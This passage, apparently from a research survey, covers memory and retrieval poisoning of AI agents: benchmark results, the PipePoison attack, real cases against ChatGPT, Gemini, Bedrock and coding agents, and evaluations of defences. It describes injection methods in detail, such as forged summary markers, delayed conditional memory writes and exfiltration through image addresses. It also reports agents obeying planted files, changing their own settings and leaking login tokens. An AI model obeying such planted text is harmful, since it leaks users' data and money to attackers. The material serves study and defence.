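| Letta | 99%, 96% | 65%, 72% | 24%, 64% | 15%, 46% | 17%, 51% |
| Mem0 | 61%, 77% | 57%, 72% | 14%, 29% | 8%, 21% | 15%, 40% |
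| Memora | 98%, 99% | 86%, 93% | 24%, 32% | 20%, 30% | 39%, 67% |

A task counts as affected if the agent achieves the attacker's aim during it, and a trajectory counts as affected if at least one later task is. The third column covers all later tasks, including runs where the system stored nothing. The share of tasks affected is therefore the product of only the third and fourth columns.

With plain text, the use rate was about a quarter or less, far below the 60% to 89% that Pulipaka and colleagues found in related agent tasks. This is probably mainly because MemoryDojo's attacker wants the same action in every later task, even when it doesn't fit the request, such as a $10 transfer during a task about updating an address.

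Four of the systems nearly always stored the plain text, but they differed widely in how often they retrieved it. Graphiti can keep the whole record of a session and still return only short facts about relationships. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, it stored the planted text exactly but returned facts that left it out. In Memora, a harmless fact can bring the planted text into the prompt because the fact is linked to the original record. Mem0 probably stored the text less often because its extraction step sometimes drops the instruction.

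Tuning the text raised the share of affected tasks by 2 to 31 percentage points. Letta had the largest increase, mostly from a higher use rate. The tuned text was only slightly more likely to reach the prompt, but the agent was far more likely to act on it. For Mem0, the attack improved at all three stages.

Yang and colleagues then tried the tuned texts with three other models, changing both the agent and the model that processes its memories. Graphiti had the fewest affected tasks with every model, but the ranking of the other systems changed. With GPT-5.4 mini, Letta put the planted text in the prompt for 82% of later tasks, but the agent acted on it in only 6% of those. The texts had been tuned for Luna, so this doesn't show that GPT-5.4 mini would resist a text tuned for it.

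### How planted text survives and spreads

Yang and colleagues separate two ways planted text can reach the prompt long after the attack. In persistence, the system retrieves an entry it wrote or changed during the poisoned session. In propagation, it retrieves planted text from an entry it wrote or changed in a later session.

At the pump company, the planted memory would persist if the assistant kept finding its original note to send invoices to the attacker's address. If the assistant follows that note, its record of the new task will mention the same address and may be saved as another memory. The next search might then return both the original instruction and a record of the assistant following it, which would look like a precedent. Deleting the first note would leave the second in place.

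With plain text, between 60% and 82% of the sessions that retrieved planted text found only original entries, between 1% and 8% found only later ones, and the rest found both. With tuned text, the share of these sessions that found at least one later entry was higher by an average of 22 percentage points across the five systems, and in Letta it rose from 23% to 54%. MemoryDojo leaves retrieved memories out of the record it passes to the memory system, so this growth can't come from the system saving its own search results again.

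Use rates were higher where the planted instruction spread more. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching memories make an instruction look like an established rule. Higher use could also cause the spread, since an agent that obeys more often produces more records of obeying. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

### Does the effect fade?

In the trajectories with mixed domains, the planted memory's effect weakened over time in four of the five systems. The share of tasks affected was lower more than 30 tasks after the attack than in the first ten. In the fifth system, Letta, the share stayed at around 15% throughout. Letta continued to retrieve the planted text for more than half the tasks, probably because the text had entered the core memory, which is included in every prompt.

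Mixing the domains also weakened the attack, much as unrelated requests did in the study by Pulipaka and colleagues. With Letta, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 38% of later tasks in the same domain as that aim and 6% of tasks in other domains. With Graphiti, the figures were 11% and 0%.

A memory gives more protection if it already holds a long history when the attack arrives. For the final set of trajectories, Yang and colleagues loaded each memory with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation, roughly 500 messages, before the first task. They ran each of the 31 trajectories with four aims, for 124 runs per system. The table compares the same tasks with and without this history.

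| Memory system | Later tasks with planted text in the prompt | Later tasks affected | Trajectories affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70%, 38% | 8.2%, 4.7% | 47%, 31% |
| Graphiti | 13%, 5% | 2.7%, 1.5% | 25%, 13% |
| Letta | 56%, 8% | 14.3%, 0% | 38%, 0% |
| Mem0 | 38%, 19% | 6.4%, 2.6% | 32%, 22% |
| Memora | 74%, 44% | 8.4%, 5.3% | 60%, 45% |

The systems stored the planted text at nearly the same rate as before, but it then competed with many more genuine memories at retrieval. Sunil and colleagues saw a similar effect with a few genuine records about the same patient. Here the competing conversations were unrelated to the tasks, yet they still roughly halved retrieval of the planted text in most of the systems.

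Memora's figures of 5.32% of tasks and 45.16% of trajectories describe the same results. An average of 21 tasks followed the attack in each trajectory. The attack affected about 138 of the 2,596 later tasks, spread over 56 of the 124 trajectories, or about two and a half tasks per affected trajectory. The 5% rate is a poor result for an attacker who wants the agent to recommend a hotel every time, but the 45% rate matters more to one who needs a single bank transfer.

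Letta went from the highest share of affected tasks to none. Yang and colleagues suggest that the older memories influence what Letta promotes to its core memory and how it summarises it, so the planted text is seldom stored permanently. This doesn't show that Letta is safe, because even with no successes in 124 runs, the true share of affected trajectories could be 2% or 3%. The optimiser was also run on memories that started out empty, so an attacker who tuned a text against a full one might do better.

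The timing of the attack had a similar effect. When Yang and colleagues planted the tuned text halfway through the single-domain trajectories, the share of later tasks affected fell from 46% to 7% in Letta and from 44% to 32% in A-MEM, but rose from 21% to 25% in Mem0. A new user's assistant may therefore be more vulnerable than one with months of memories, though this depends on the design.

### Attacks that look harmless at first

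A planted memory can stay inactive until a suitable request arrives, so a test that checks each step separately may miss the attack. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, an article by one of the researchers, describes a University of Calgary study of 2,614 simulated attack trajectories of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Some attacks were hard to tell from normal behaviour for much of the interaction. Slow drift and backdoor triggering in particular could pass checks of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions.

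The article gives no success rates and no figures for how long the delays lasted, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is. In MemoryDojo, an agent using A-MEM and exposed to tuned text carried out the attacker's aim during the poisoned session in 19% of runs and in at least one later task in 71%. In three of the five systems, tuning made the text less likely to work immediately and more likely to work later. With Mem0, immediate success fell from 21% to 10% while the share of later tasks affected rose from 8% to 21%, so a test that stopped after the first session would have made the tuned text look weaker.

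### Tuning a text for all three stages

Attackers who tailor a text to one stage can make it less effective at another. For example, an attacker might surround a false account number in an email with phrases that employees use when they ask about payments, so that the number is retrieved. The assistant might then summarise the email as a general message about payments and leave out the number, or keep the number but drop the phrases that would have matched an employee's question.

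In September 2026, Zang and colleagues measured both problems by running four earlier attacks, including those by Pulipaka and colleagues and by Torres and colleagues, on four memory systems with 100 test cases. Changes meant to improve retrieval lowered the average write rate from 59.4% to 47.3%. The systems retrieved the text 93.1% of the time when the researchers placed the original directly in the store, and 77.9% of the time when they processed it first. A test that skips the writing stage will therefore overestimate retrieval.

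The PipePoison attack improves its planted text by running the whole chain of memory writing, retrieval and use on local copies of agents. The attacker fills each copy's memory with harmless notes on the target subject, so that the planted text has to compete for retrieval. After each run, the program measures how well the text did at each stage and focuses the next revision on the stage that most limits the overall result. Improving retrieval doesn't help, for instance, if the assistant still discards the account number.

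For an attack on unknown agents, the program tests each version of the text on several local set-ups with different frameworks, memory systems, language models and embedding models. It gives more weight to results that are stable across them, so the text is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one set-up.

Zang and colleagues tested PipePoison on 12 combinations of three agent frameworks and four memory systems. When the attacker's local copy matched the victim's set-up, PipePoison's overall success rate was 19.1 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier attack. When the victim's set-up was entirely different from the local ones, it was still 16 points higher. The second result matters more for attacks from the open web, because someone who posts a poisoned page usually can't know which agent will read it.

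## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

Zang and colleagues tested PipePoison only on agents they had set up themselves. Outside the laboratory, security researchers have successfully attacked commercial products, and investigators have found text that strangers planted in attempts to attack real users. Confirming that an attempt caused harm is harder, because someone has to trace a wrong payment or a leaked file back to the planted text.

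### Attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini and Amazon's agents

In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed his report, treating it as a model safety issue, not a security problem. A month later he reported a more damaging version of the attack, which he describes in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* on his blog, Embrace The Red.

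In that demonstration, the user asks ChatGPT to read a web page. Instructions on the page make ChatGPT save a memory with an instruction to put an invisible image in its replies. The image is on the attacker's server, and its address contains the user's messages and ChatGPT's answers. When the app loads the image, it sends this text to the attacker. Because the memory persists, the leak continues in every later chat.

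OpenAI had added a check for such image addresses to the web version in December 2023, but the macOS app still let them through. OpenAI fixed the app in September 2024, which stopped the leak, but Rehberger could still plant memories through a web page. Pulipaka and colleagues' tests on the live ChatGPT site suggest that this was still possible in 2026.

Google had restricted memory writes too. Gemini generally doesn't use sensitive tools, including its memory tool, while processing untrusted content. Rehberger got around this in late 2024 by delaying the write, as he describes in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. He gave Gemini a document about Albert Einstein containing a hidden instruction. Gemini's summary then ended with an instruction to save certain false details if the user answered "yes", "sure" or "no", and a question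 inviting one of those answers. When he replied, Gemini treated the save as his own request and recorded that he was 102 years old. The conditional commands in Dash and colleagues' benchmark work the same way.

An attentive user could have caught this, because the condition was visible in the summary and Gemini shows a notice when it saves a memory. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low, and had not committed to a fix when Rehberger published. After one of his earlier attacks, it had limited Gemini's ability to display links, which removed the known way to get data out, but according to Techzine it did not address the delayed commands. Google also blocked a leak that the security company Tenable reported in April 2025. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes how a hidden instruction made Gemini put saved details about the user, such as name and job title, into a web address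 and open it. Both companies have found it easier to block data leaks than to prevent false memories, probably because an assistant with a memory is supposed to save things it reads about the user.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked a different kind of memory in October 2025. For *When AI Remembers Too Much*, Royce Lu and Jay Chen built a travel chatbot on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a platform for building agents. When a session ends, a model summarises it, and the platform adds the summary to the agent's instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to a year.

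The summarising model's prompt includes any web pages the agent has read. Lu and Chen wrote a page with forged markers that seemed to end the recorded conversation and start another one. The text between the markers looked like part of the model's own instructions, so the model copied it into the summary. The chatbot behaved normally while it read the page because the hidden text targeted the summary, not the conversation. In a later session, the chatbot booked a trip for the user and also sent the details to the attacker's server.

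Lu and Chen had left Amazon's optional protection against prompt attacks off. Amazon told them that turning it on would be an effective defence, but their article reports no test of that. It also gives no success rate, so their work shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

In April 2026, Unit 42 reported a simpler weakness in Bedrock AgentCore, another Amazon platform for agents. AgentCore's starter toolkit gave each agent permission to read and change the memories of every other agent in the same account, according to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'*. Amazon replied that these automatic permissions "should never be used in a production system". An attacker who took over one agent in such an account would have the direct write access that AgentPoison assumes.

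### "Summarize with AI" buttons

The clearest evidence of strangers trying to write to the memory of people's assistants comes from advertising. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its researchers had examined 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found over 50 prompts intended to make assistants remember a company favourably. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries.

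The prompts are in the links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens an assistant such as ChatGPT or Copilot with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary of the page, then tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also contain advertising copy for the assistant to store. If a pump supplier had such a button on its blog, an employee who clicked it for a summary could leave their employer's assistant with a lasting preference for that supplier.

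These prompts reach the assistant as the user's own message, so a defence that separates the user's instructions from outside content could mistake them for the user's instructions.

Microsoft calls the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning. All the companies involved were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free tools for making the buttons are advertised as helping websites "build presence in AI memory". In *Manipulating AI Summarization Features* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier compares the practice to search-engine optimisation and expects it to become a big business.

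Microsoft did not measure any effect on later answers, or publish how many people clicked the links or how many assistants stored the memory. Its researchers showed an assistant saving such a memory from a made-up website, but their example of a finance chief who picks a cloud supplier on poisoned advice is hypothetical. They also say that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours people had reported in Copilot no longer occurred after Microsoft added protections.

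Even so, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, classifies the finding as harm that has already occurred. It also puts the number of companies at over 50, apparently confusing companies with prompts. Anyone who counts incidents from such databases will count some attempts as harm.

### Planted instruction files

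Criminals have targeted the instruction files that coding agents load at the start of a session. In May 2026, the security company Socket described TrapDoor, a campaign that used more than 34 malicious packages in three public libraries of program code. According to The Hacker News (2026), the packages steal passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Several also plant instructions in CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules, the instruction files for Claude Code and the code editor Cursor. These files could remain after a developer deletes the package.

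The attackers also submitted changes to popular open-source projects, including LangChain, that would have added files with hidden instructions for an agent to run a "security scan". The scan would have found the developer's secrets and sent them out. Socket thinks the attackers were testing whether such files could get through the normal process for outside contributions. TrapDoor is evidence that attackers try to alter instruction files, but not that they try to alter the notes an agent writes for itself. The Hacker News does not report that any project accepted the changes or that any agent followed the instructions.

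Another case came closer to success. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes an AGENTS.md file that the company Forever Security found on a customer's computer. Several coding agents recognise AGENTS.md as an instruction file, and this one targeted OpenAI's agent Codex. It looked like a long, dull set of engineering guidelines, but it told the agent to install a malicious package. Forever's software stopped the attack. Nobody knows how the file got there, but a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without asking.

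Forever's researchers then tested the file themselves, mostly with a harmless program in place of the package. Codex ran the program in more than 90% of attempts. It also changed its own settings for the whole computer, so later sessions in any folder would run the attacker's command. For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file with instructions to send the agent's traffic through a server they controlled. Claude did so about half the time, and the traffic included a login token that let them take over the account. Help Net Security doesn't give the number of attempts or the model versions. Forever sells protection against such attacks, so someone else should repeat the tests.

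The malicious package is no longer in the public library, but Forever's researchers believe OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as intended. The researchers advise people not to start coding agents in the Downloads folder.

Planted instructions also turn up in the skills people share for agents. Ox Security, another security company, scanned 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that Ox found prompt injection or tool poisoning (hostile instructions in a tool's description) in 26% of the skills it flagged as suspicious. The share among all skills would be much lower.

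### Propaganda in chatbot answers

When a chatbot searches the web, its retrieval corpus is open to anyone who can publish a page. The most disputed example of someone exploiting this is Pravda, a network of websites that republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It had about 150 sites in March 2025, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a research group, had warned in February that the network seemed aimed more at chatbots than at people, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

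Lawfare reports that NewsGuard, which audits chatbots, tested ten of them in March 2025 on false claims that Pravda had spread. NewsGuard repeated the test with five such claims in January 2026, and Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA* gives the results of both rounds. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found little evidence of grooming in their own small audit. They think chatbots sometimes use Pravda because of data voids, subjects on which credible sources have published little. Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, an opinion article by researchers who make the same argument, includes figures from their tests.

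Three more tests followed in 2026. The German broadcaster NDR sent chatbots 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. The think tank Demos studied claims by another Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, and InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) summarises the study's results. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage.

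| Test | Questions and systems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims spread by Pravda, ten chatbots | Repeated the claim in 33% of cases |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Five false claims linked to Pravda | Repeated the claim in half of cases |
| Researchers in Al Jazeera | Their own set of prompts | False claims in 5% of answers; Pravda sites in 8%, mostly to debunk them |
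| NDR, 2026 | 30 queries | Named Pravda as a source twice |
| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 answers from five models | About one in six supported the claims; 52% refuted them |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | Repeated contested or false claims in 70% and 71% |

The results range from 5% to 71% largely because the researchers asked about different things and counted differently. The Global Disinformation Index included contested claims as well as false ones, and it picked the subjects on which the data-void explanation predicts the worst answers. None of the figures measures how often ordinary users get a false answer, because that depends on how often they ask about obscure subjects.

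A chatbot repeating a claim also doesn't prove that it got the claim from a Pravda page, because the network copies material that appears elsewhere. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search the web, so some answers may have come from what the model learned in training.

Riddle argues that the two explanations are compatible, because propaganda does best where reliable information is scarce. Similarly, in laboratory tests, genuine passages on the same subject often weakened attacks that used planted documents. A publisher with millions of articles can fill many gaps in coverage without knowing which questions people will ask. But the evidence for data voids suggests that volume achieves much less on subjects that credible outlets cover well.

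A chatbot's answer can also depend on the language of the question. Journalists at France 24 repeated a test by Nordic reporters, asking Microsoft's Copilot whether a Dane had died in an attack on a flight school in Ukraine. Pplware reports that Copilot correctly said the story was false in English and French, but said it was true in Finnish, Danish and Slovene. Fact-checkers publish less in smaller languages, which leaves fewer corrections for a chatbot to retrieve.

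NDR's journalists also warn that the network uses Wikipedia. The 6.5% figure that Zou and colleagues cite for malicious edits to Wikipedia comes from a 2023 study by Carlini and colleagues and concerns training data. Developers often train models on snapshots, copies of the whole encyclopedia made at regular intervals. An attacker who can predict when the copying program will reach a page can insert false text just beforehand, and the snapshot will keep it even if an editor soon removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated conservatively that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of the documents this way, but they did not count real malicious edits. The estimate also applies to a retrieval corpus built from a snapshot, but much less to a system that searches the live site.

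### Is memory poisoning still mainly a researchers' attack?

In November 2026, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, told IT Pro that most demonstrations of memory poisoning still came from researchers and that attackers were not yet using it widely. He said this gives organisations time to prepare (*What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*). The article was prompted by a warning from another security company, Forcepoint. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes the warning as a threat model, an analysis of what attackers could do.

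The public evidence supports his view on theft through an agent's own notes. Researchers carried out the attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini and Bedrock, and the criminals behind TrapDoor and the Downloads file targeted instruction files. No report on these cases identifies anyone who lost money or data because of a planted memory. But if memory poisoning includes the 31 companies that tried to make assistants remember them, he understates how common attempts already are.

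The lack of known victims is also weak evidence that there are none. Kasabji points out that an attack may involve no malware or stolen password for security software to find, and that its effect may come weeks later. Microsoft found the advertising prompts because they were in links, and Forever found the AGENTS.md file because its software was monitoring the agent. A false account number in an email that an assistant summarised in March would leave no such trace. If the pump company paid that account in April, it would probably report the payment as ordinary invoice fraud.

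## How well do defences against planted documents hold?

An operator can act against a planted document before the retriever ranks it, before it enters the prompt, while the model writes its answer, or after someone complains about a wrong answer. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences against 13 attacks in their benchmark, RAG Security Bench. Methods that detect and remove planted texts made almost no difference to most attacks. Methods that change the prompt or the retrieval procedure helped against attacks that cause refusals, but did little against attacks that plant a chosen false answer. Combining the two kinds of method worked best, but only partly reduced the damage.

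### Filters that look for odd text

The simplest filters look for text that no person would write. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

Gibberish usually has high perplexity, so a filter can reject every text above some threshold. *RAGPart & RAGMask* reports perplexities measured with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Unaltered documents scored 143. Texts optimised with HotFlip scored 989 when the target was Contriever and 5,726 when it was ANCE, so a filter would catch both. But documents with the user's question inserted, as in PoisonedRAG's black-box version, scored 119, lower than the unaltered ones. HotFlip texts for the newer retriever Multilingual E5 scored only 113 on the same question set, so gradient attacks don't always have high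 perplexity either.

In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) ran a perplexity filter on the texts that Zou and colleagues released with PoisonedRAG. They set the threshold to keep about 99% of genuine texts, and the filter missed every planted one.

Paraphrasing defences reword the question or the documents to break the match between them. Zou and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG keeps most of its success when the question is reworded. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, a language model reworded the documents instead. This worked against gradient attacks but failed against fluent text, probably because rewording a page about Norrby Steel's bank account doesn't change its subject.

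FilterRAG is a supervised filter, meaning it learns from examples labelled as planted or genuine. According to Kumar and Sahaym, its published evaluation gives no false-alarm rate, so an operator can't tell how many genuine documents it would remove.

### Weakening the match with the question

RAGPart and RAGMask work on the retriever. RAGPart splits each document into fragments, embeds them, and averages the embeddings in every combination of, say, three. Each combination produces a separate ranking of the corpus, and the model receives the documents that appear near the top most often.

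Five fragments give ten combinations of three. If an attacker has put optimised gibberish in two of the fragments, nine of the ten combinations include at least one bad fragment, but only three include both. The paper's analysis assumes that averaging dilutes a single bad fragment enough to make it harmless. Under that assumption, the planted document gets only three votes out of ten.

RAGMask hides a few tokens at a time in each of the top-ranked documents. If hiding them sharply lowers a document's similarity to the question, RAGMask removes those tokens and ranks the document again.

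In the paper's tests, both methods made the retriever return fewer planted documents, whether the attack used gibberish or fluent text. However, those attacks took documents unrelated to the question and added text to get them retrieved, whereas a false page about Norrby's account is relevant throughout. According to the paper itself, neither method can stop a document that simply gives a false answer to the question. Even if RAGMask cut the copied question out of every PoisonedRAG text, the false passages would remain, and they often work without the copied question.

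### One vote for each passage

Other defences are designed to limit the influence of planted text that does reach the model. CorruptRAG works because one text can discredit all the others in the same prompt. If the model answers from each passage separately, a planted text can affect only one of those answers.

Suppose the retriever returns k passages, k′ of them planted, and the system chooses the most common answer. If every genuine passage leads to the true answer, that answer gets k − k′ votes and the attacker's gets at most k′. The true answer therefore wins when

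$$k-k'>k' \quad\text{or}\quad k'<\frac{k}{2}$$

This guarantee holds whatever the planted texts contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. With ten passages, the vote tolerates four planted ones.

In practice, many genuine passages don't contain the answer. Suppose u of the original k passages do, and the model replies "I don't know" to the rest. Each planted text pushes one passage out of the results, in the worst case a useful one. The true answer then gets at least u − k′ votes and the planted answer at most k′, so the true answer is certain to win if u > 2k′. With one planted text among ten passages, three useful passages are enough. The pump company might have them in the contract, the supplier list and an old invoice.

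The vote fails if planted texts fill the prompt. In PoisonedRAG's main experiment on Natural Questions, planted texts took up nearly all five places in the prompt, so the attacker would nearly always win a vote.

### What the certificates guarantee

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, built a system called RobustRAG on this principle. Votes are hard to count in free text because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and has the model write a final answer from the most common ones. Another version combines the probabilities the model gives each possible next token. Each probability is between 0 and 1, which limits how much one planted text can shift the total.

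RobustRAG can also issue a certificate for a particular question. If M scores a response r′ against the correct answer a, the certificate is a number τ for which

$$M(r',a)\ge\tau$$

for every response an attacker could cause with up to k′ planted passages of any content, in any position. When M is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, τ = 1 means that no such attack can make the answer wrong.

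Xiang and colleagues mostly allowed the attacker one planted passage in ten. In their headline result, on questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and had a certificate for 38%. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly and had no certificates. The other 33% of questions that RobustRAG answered correctly had no certificate, so an attack on them might succeed. In tests with actual attacks, including PoisonedRAG, the attack success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%. The models were Mistral-7B, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, all from 2023 or earlier.

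*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) compares whole answers instead of keywords. The model again answers from each passage separately, and a smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, and the first model writes the final answer from the full text of those passages. If two groups tie for largest, the system keeps the one with higher-ranked passages.

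With a perfect contradiction checker, this method also tolerates any k′ < k/2. The genuine passages form a consistent group of k − k′, while a group containing a planted text can't include any genuine ones and so has at most k′ members. For an imperfect checker, the proof allows at most k/5 planted passages. It shows that, when k is large, the probability that the chosen group contains no planted text is at least 1 − e^(−O(k)). The checker must also be accurate, and in particular the probability that it wrongly reports a contradiction between two genuine answers must be below μ/m, where m is the number of genuine passages and μ is less than ½. For nine genuine passages that means less than 5.6%, and the limit gets stricter as the system retrieves more genuine passages. The theorem gives no figure for a system that retrieves ten passages, so evidence for such systems has to come from experiments.

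Shen and colleagues tested both methods with GPT-4o mini by putting a prompt injection in one of ten passages. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions answered correctly and a quality score out of 100 for written biographies.

| System | Questions, no attack | Questions, top passage attacked | Questions, bottom passage attacked | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, bottom passage attacked |
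|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

Without an attack, RobustRAG lowered scores by six points on the questions and 20 on the biographies, because a list of keywords loses much of a long text's content. ReliabilityRAG lowered scores by about one point on each. Both need a separate model call for every passage, which adds to the running cost.

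These defences also work best when one passage is enough to answer the question. If one document names Norrby's bank and another gives that bank's payment code, neither alone is enough to find the code for Norrby's bank. RobustRAG can put neighbouring passages in small groups, but that helps only if the two passages needed are neighbours.

ReliabilityRAG's preference for higher-ranked passages makes sense for web search, because search engine companies have spent decades fighting attempts to manipulate their rankings. It makes less sense for a retriever that ranks by embedding similarity alone, since PoisonedRAG's texts are designed to rank highest.

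Kumar and Sahaym tested their own version of the contradiction check with five planted texts per question and ten retrieved passages, well beyond what the theorem allows. On Natural Questions, the check let through 94% of the planted texts and removed 46% of the genuine ones. The planted texts all supported the same false answer, so they often formed the largest consistent group.

### Texts that resemble one another

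An attacker who plants five texts for one question usually writes five similar texts. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) therefore clusters documents with similar embeddings and drops those too close to the centre of their cluster. *TrustRAG* (2025) also clusters the texts, then has the model compare the remaining passages with its own knowledge and resolve any conflicts. Its developers removed one part at a time and found that conflict resolution mattered most, but it can't help with private facts such as Norrby's account number. Clustering also fails if the attacker plants only one text, as in CorruptRAG.

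Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released clustering code on PoisonedRAG's released texts. Given five clean and five planted texts per question, the code removed 99.6% of the planted texts and 12% of the clean ones. It was less useful when given only the retriever's top five texts, as in TrustRAG's own set-up. All five were planted for 86 of the 100 questions, and the filter removed all five for 84 questions. The user then avoids a false answer but gets no help from the corpus, which is the outcome an attacker planting blocker documents wants.

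### Ranking planted texts and deciding which to remove

Many papers report filters with near-perfect detection. Kumar and Sahaym argue that these results often reflect how researchers built the planted texts. PoisonedRAG's code puts the target question in front of every planted text, so a filter can score well just by detecting that question. Of the 21 evaluations they surveyed, at least eight used planted texts that contained the question. In five others, the planted texts were unusual in length or repetitive. Twelve of the evaluations gave no false-alarm rate for the threshold they used.

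To test the effect, they deleted only the question from PoisonedRAG's texts. In a corpus of 24,295 documents, the retriever still returned 93% of the shortened texts. The table shows the share of planted texts each filter missed and, in brackets, the share of genuine texts it removed.

| Filter | Question included | Question deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% (0.5%) | 100% (0.5%) |
| RAGuard | 19% (6.5%) | 76% (6.1%) |
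| TrustRAG, clustering only | 0% (15%) | 7% (15%) |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% (2.5%) | 17% (12%) |
| A check for the question itself | 0% (2.5%) | 88% (2.3%) |

RAGuard looks for sudden changes in predictability within a text and for unusual similarity to the question. RAGDefender and TrustRAG look for texts that are similar to each other, and they held up better because the planted texts still resembled one another after the deletion. When the texts included the question, none of the published filters did better than checking whether the question was there.

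Kumar and Sahaym also distinguish a filter's ability to rank planted texts above genuine ones from its ability to remove them at a fixed threshold, which evaluations often treat as the same thing. Most filters give each text a suspicion score. A common measure of their quality, the AUROC, is the probability that a random planted text scores higher than a random genuine one. But an operator has to choose a threshold in advance. Suppose genuine texts score 0.1, planted texts score 0.9, and the filter removes everything above 0.5. If the attacker finds an edit that lowers the planted scores to 0.3, the AUROC is still a perfect 1 because every planted text still scores higher than every genuine one, but the filter no longer removes anything.

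Kumar and Sahaym tested a detector they had trained on a medical corpus where the planted texts were much shorter than the genuine ones. When they padded the planted texts to normal length with shuffled words, the detector's AUROC fell only from 1 to 0.953, but the share of planted texts it missed at its original threshold rose from zero to 98.6%. With a new threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, it would have missed 32%. TrustRAG's clustering, which had caught all the short texts, missed 83% of the padded ones.

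They then built an adaptive attack on their own detector. The attack reworded each planted text using up to 500 test queries, and 97.7% of the texts got past the detector. They ran the same texts against the other filters without tuning the texts to those filters, so those results are a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

The experiments used only 40 test questions per corpus, and the researchers wrote their own versions of most of the filters. They also used published templates to write the planted texts for three of the four corpora. The result for the deleted question is the most convincing because it uses the original attack's texts.

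Deleting the question weakens the attack, because Contriever then returns only about half as many planted texts in its top five. A filter for copied questions may therefore be worth having, although it could also remove legitimate pages of frequently asked questions. In a corpus of financial documents, the simple check removed 30% of genuine texts.

### What a lower success rate can hide

Defences are usually judged by how far they lower the ASR. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, instead save four answers to each question, with and without planted texts and with and without the defence. Let P be the share of questions on which the defence removes the attacker's answer, and J the share on which the attacker's answer appears only with the defence. The real improvement under attack is

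$$N=P-J=r_{p0}-r_{p1}$$

where r_p0 and r_p1 are the shares of replies with the attacker's answer before and after adding the defence. They calculate the change on an unpoisoned corpus separately, because a defence can cause errors there too.

Dahal and Xiong tested adapted versions of TrustRAG and RobustRAG's keyword method on Llama 3 8B, using 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions and five retrieved passages per question. With one planted text on HotpotQA, TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 replies but introduced it in 20 others, so the number of replies containing it stayed at 60. With five planted texts, TrustRAG removed the answer from 65 replies and introduced it in one, which cut the number from 96 to 32.

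These counts include any reply that contains the attacker's answer, even one that rejects it. The researchers read all 40 pairs of replies that had changed in the test with one planted text. They confirmed 16 of the 20 cases where the defence seemed to remove the attacker's answer, but only six of the 20 where it seemed to introduce it. In the other 14 of those, the defended reply mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it.

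GPT-4o mini then judged whether each reply endorsed the false answer. The table shows how many replies out of 100 endorsed it on Natural Questions with one planted text.

| Defence | Contains the false answer | Endorses the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 42 |
| RobustRAG's keyword method | 42 | 20 |
| TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |
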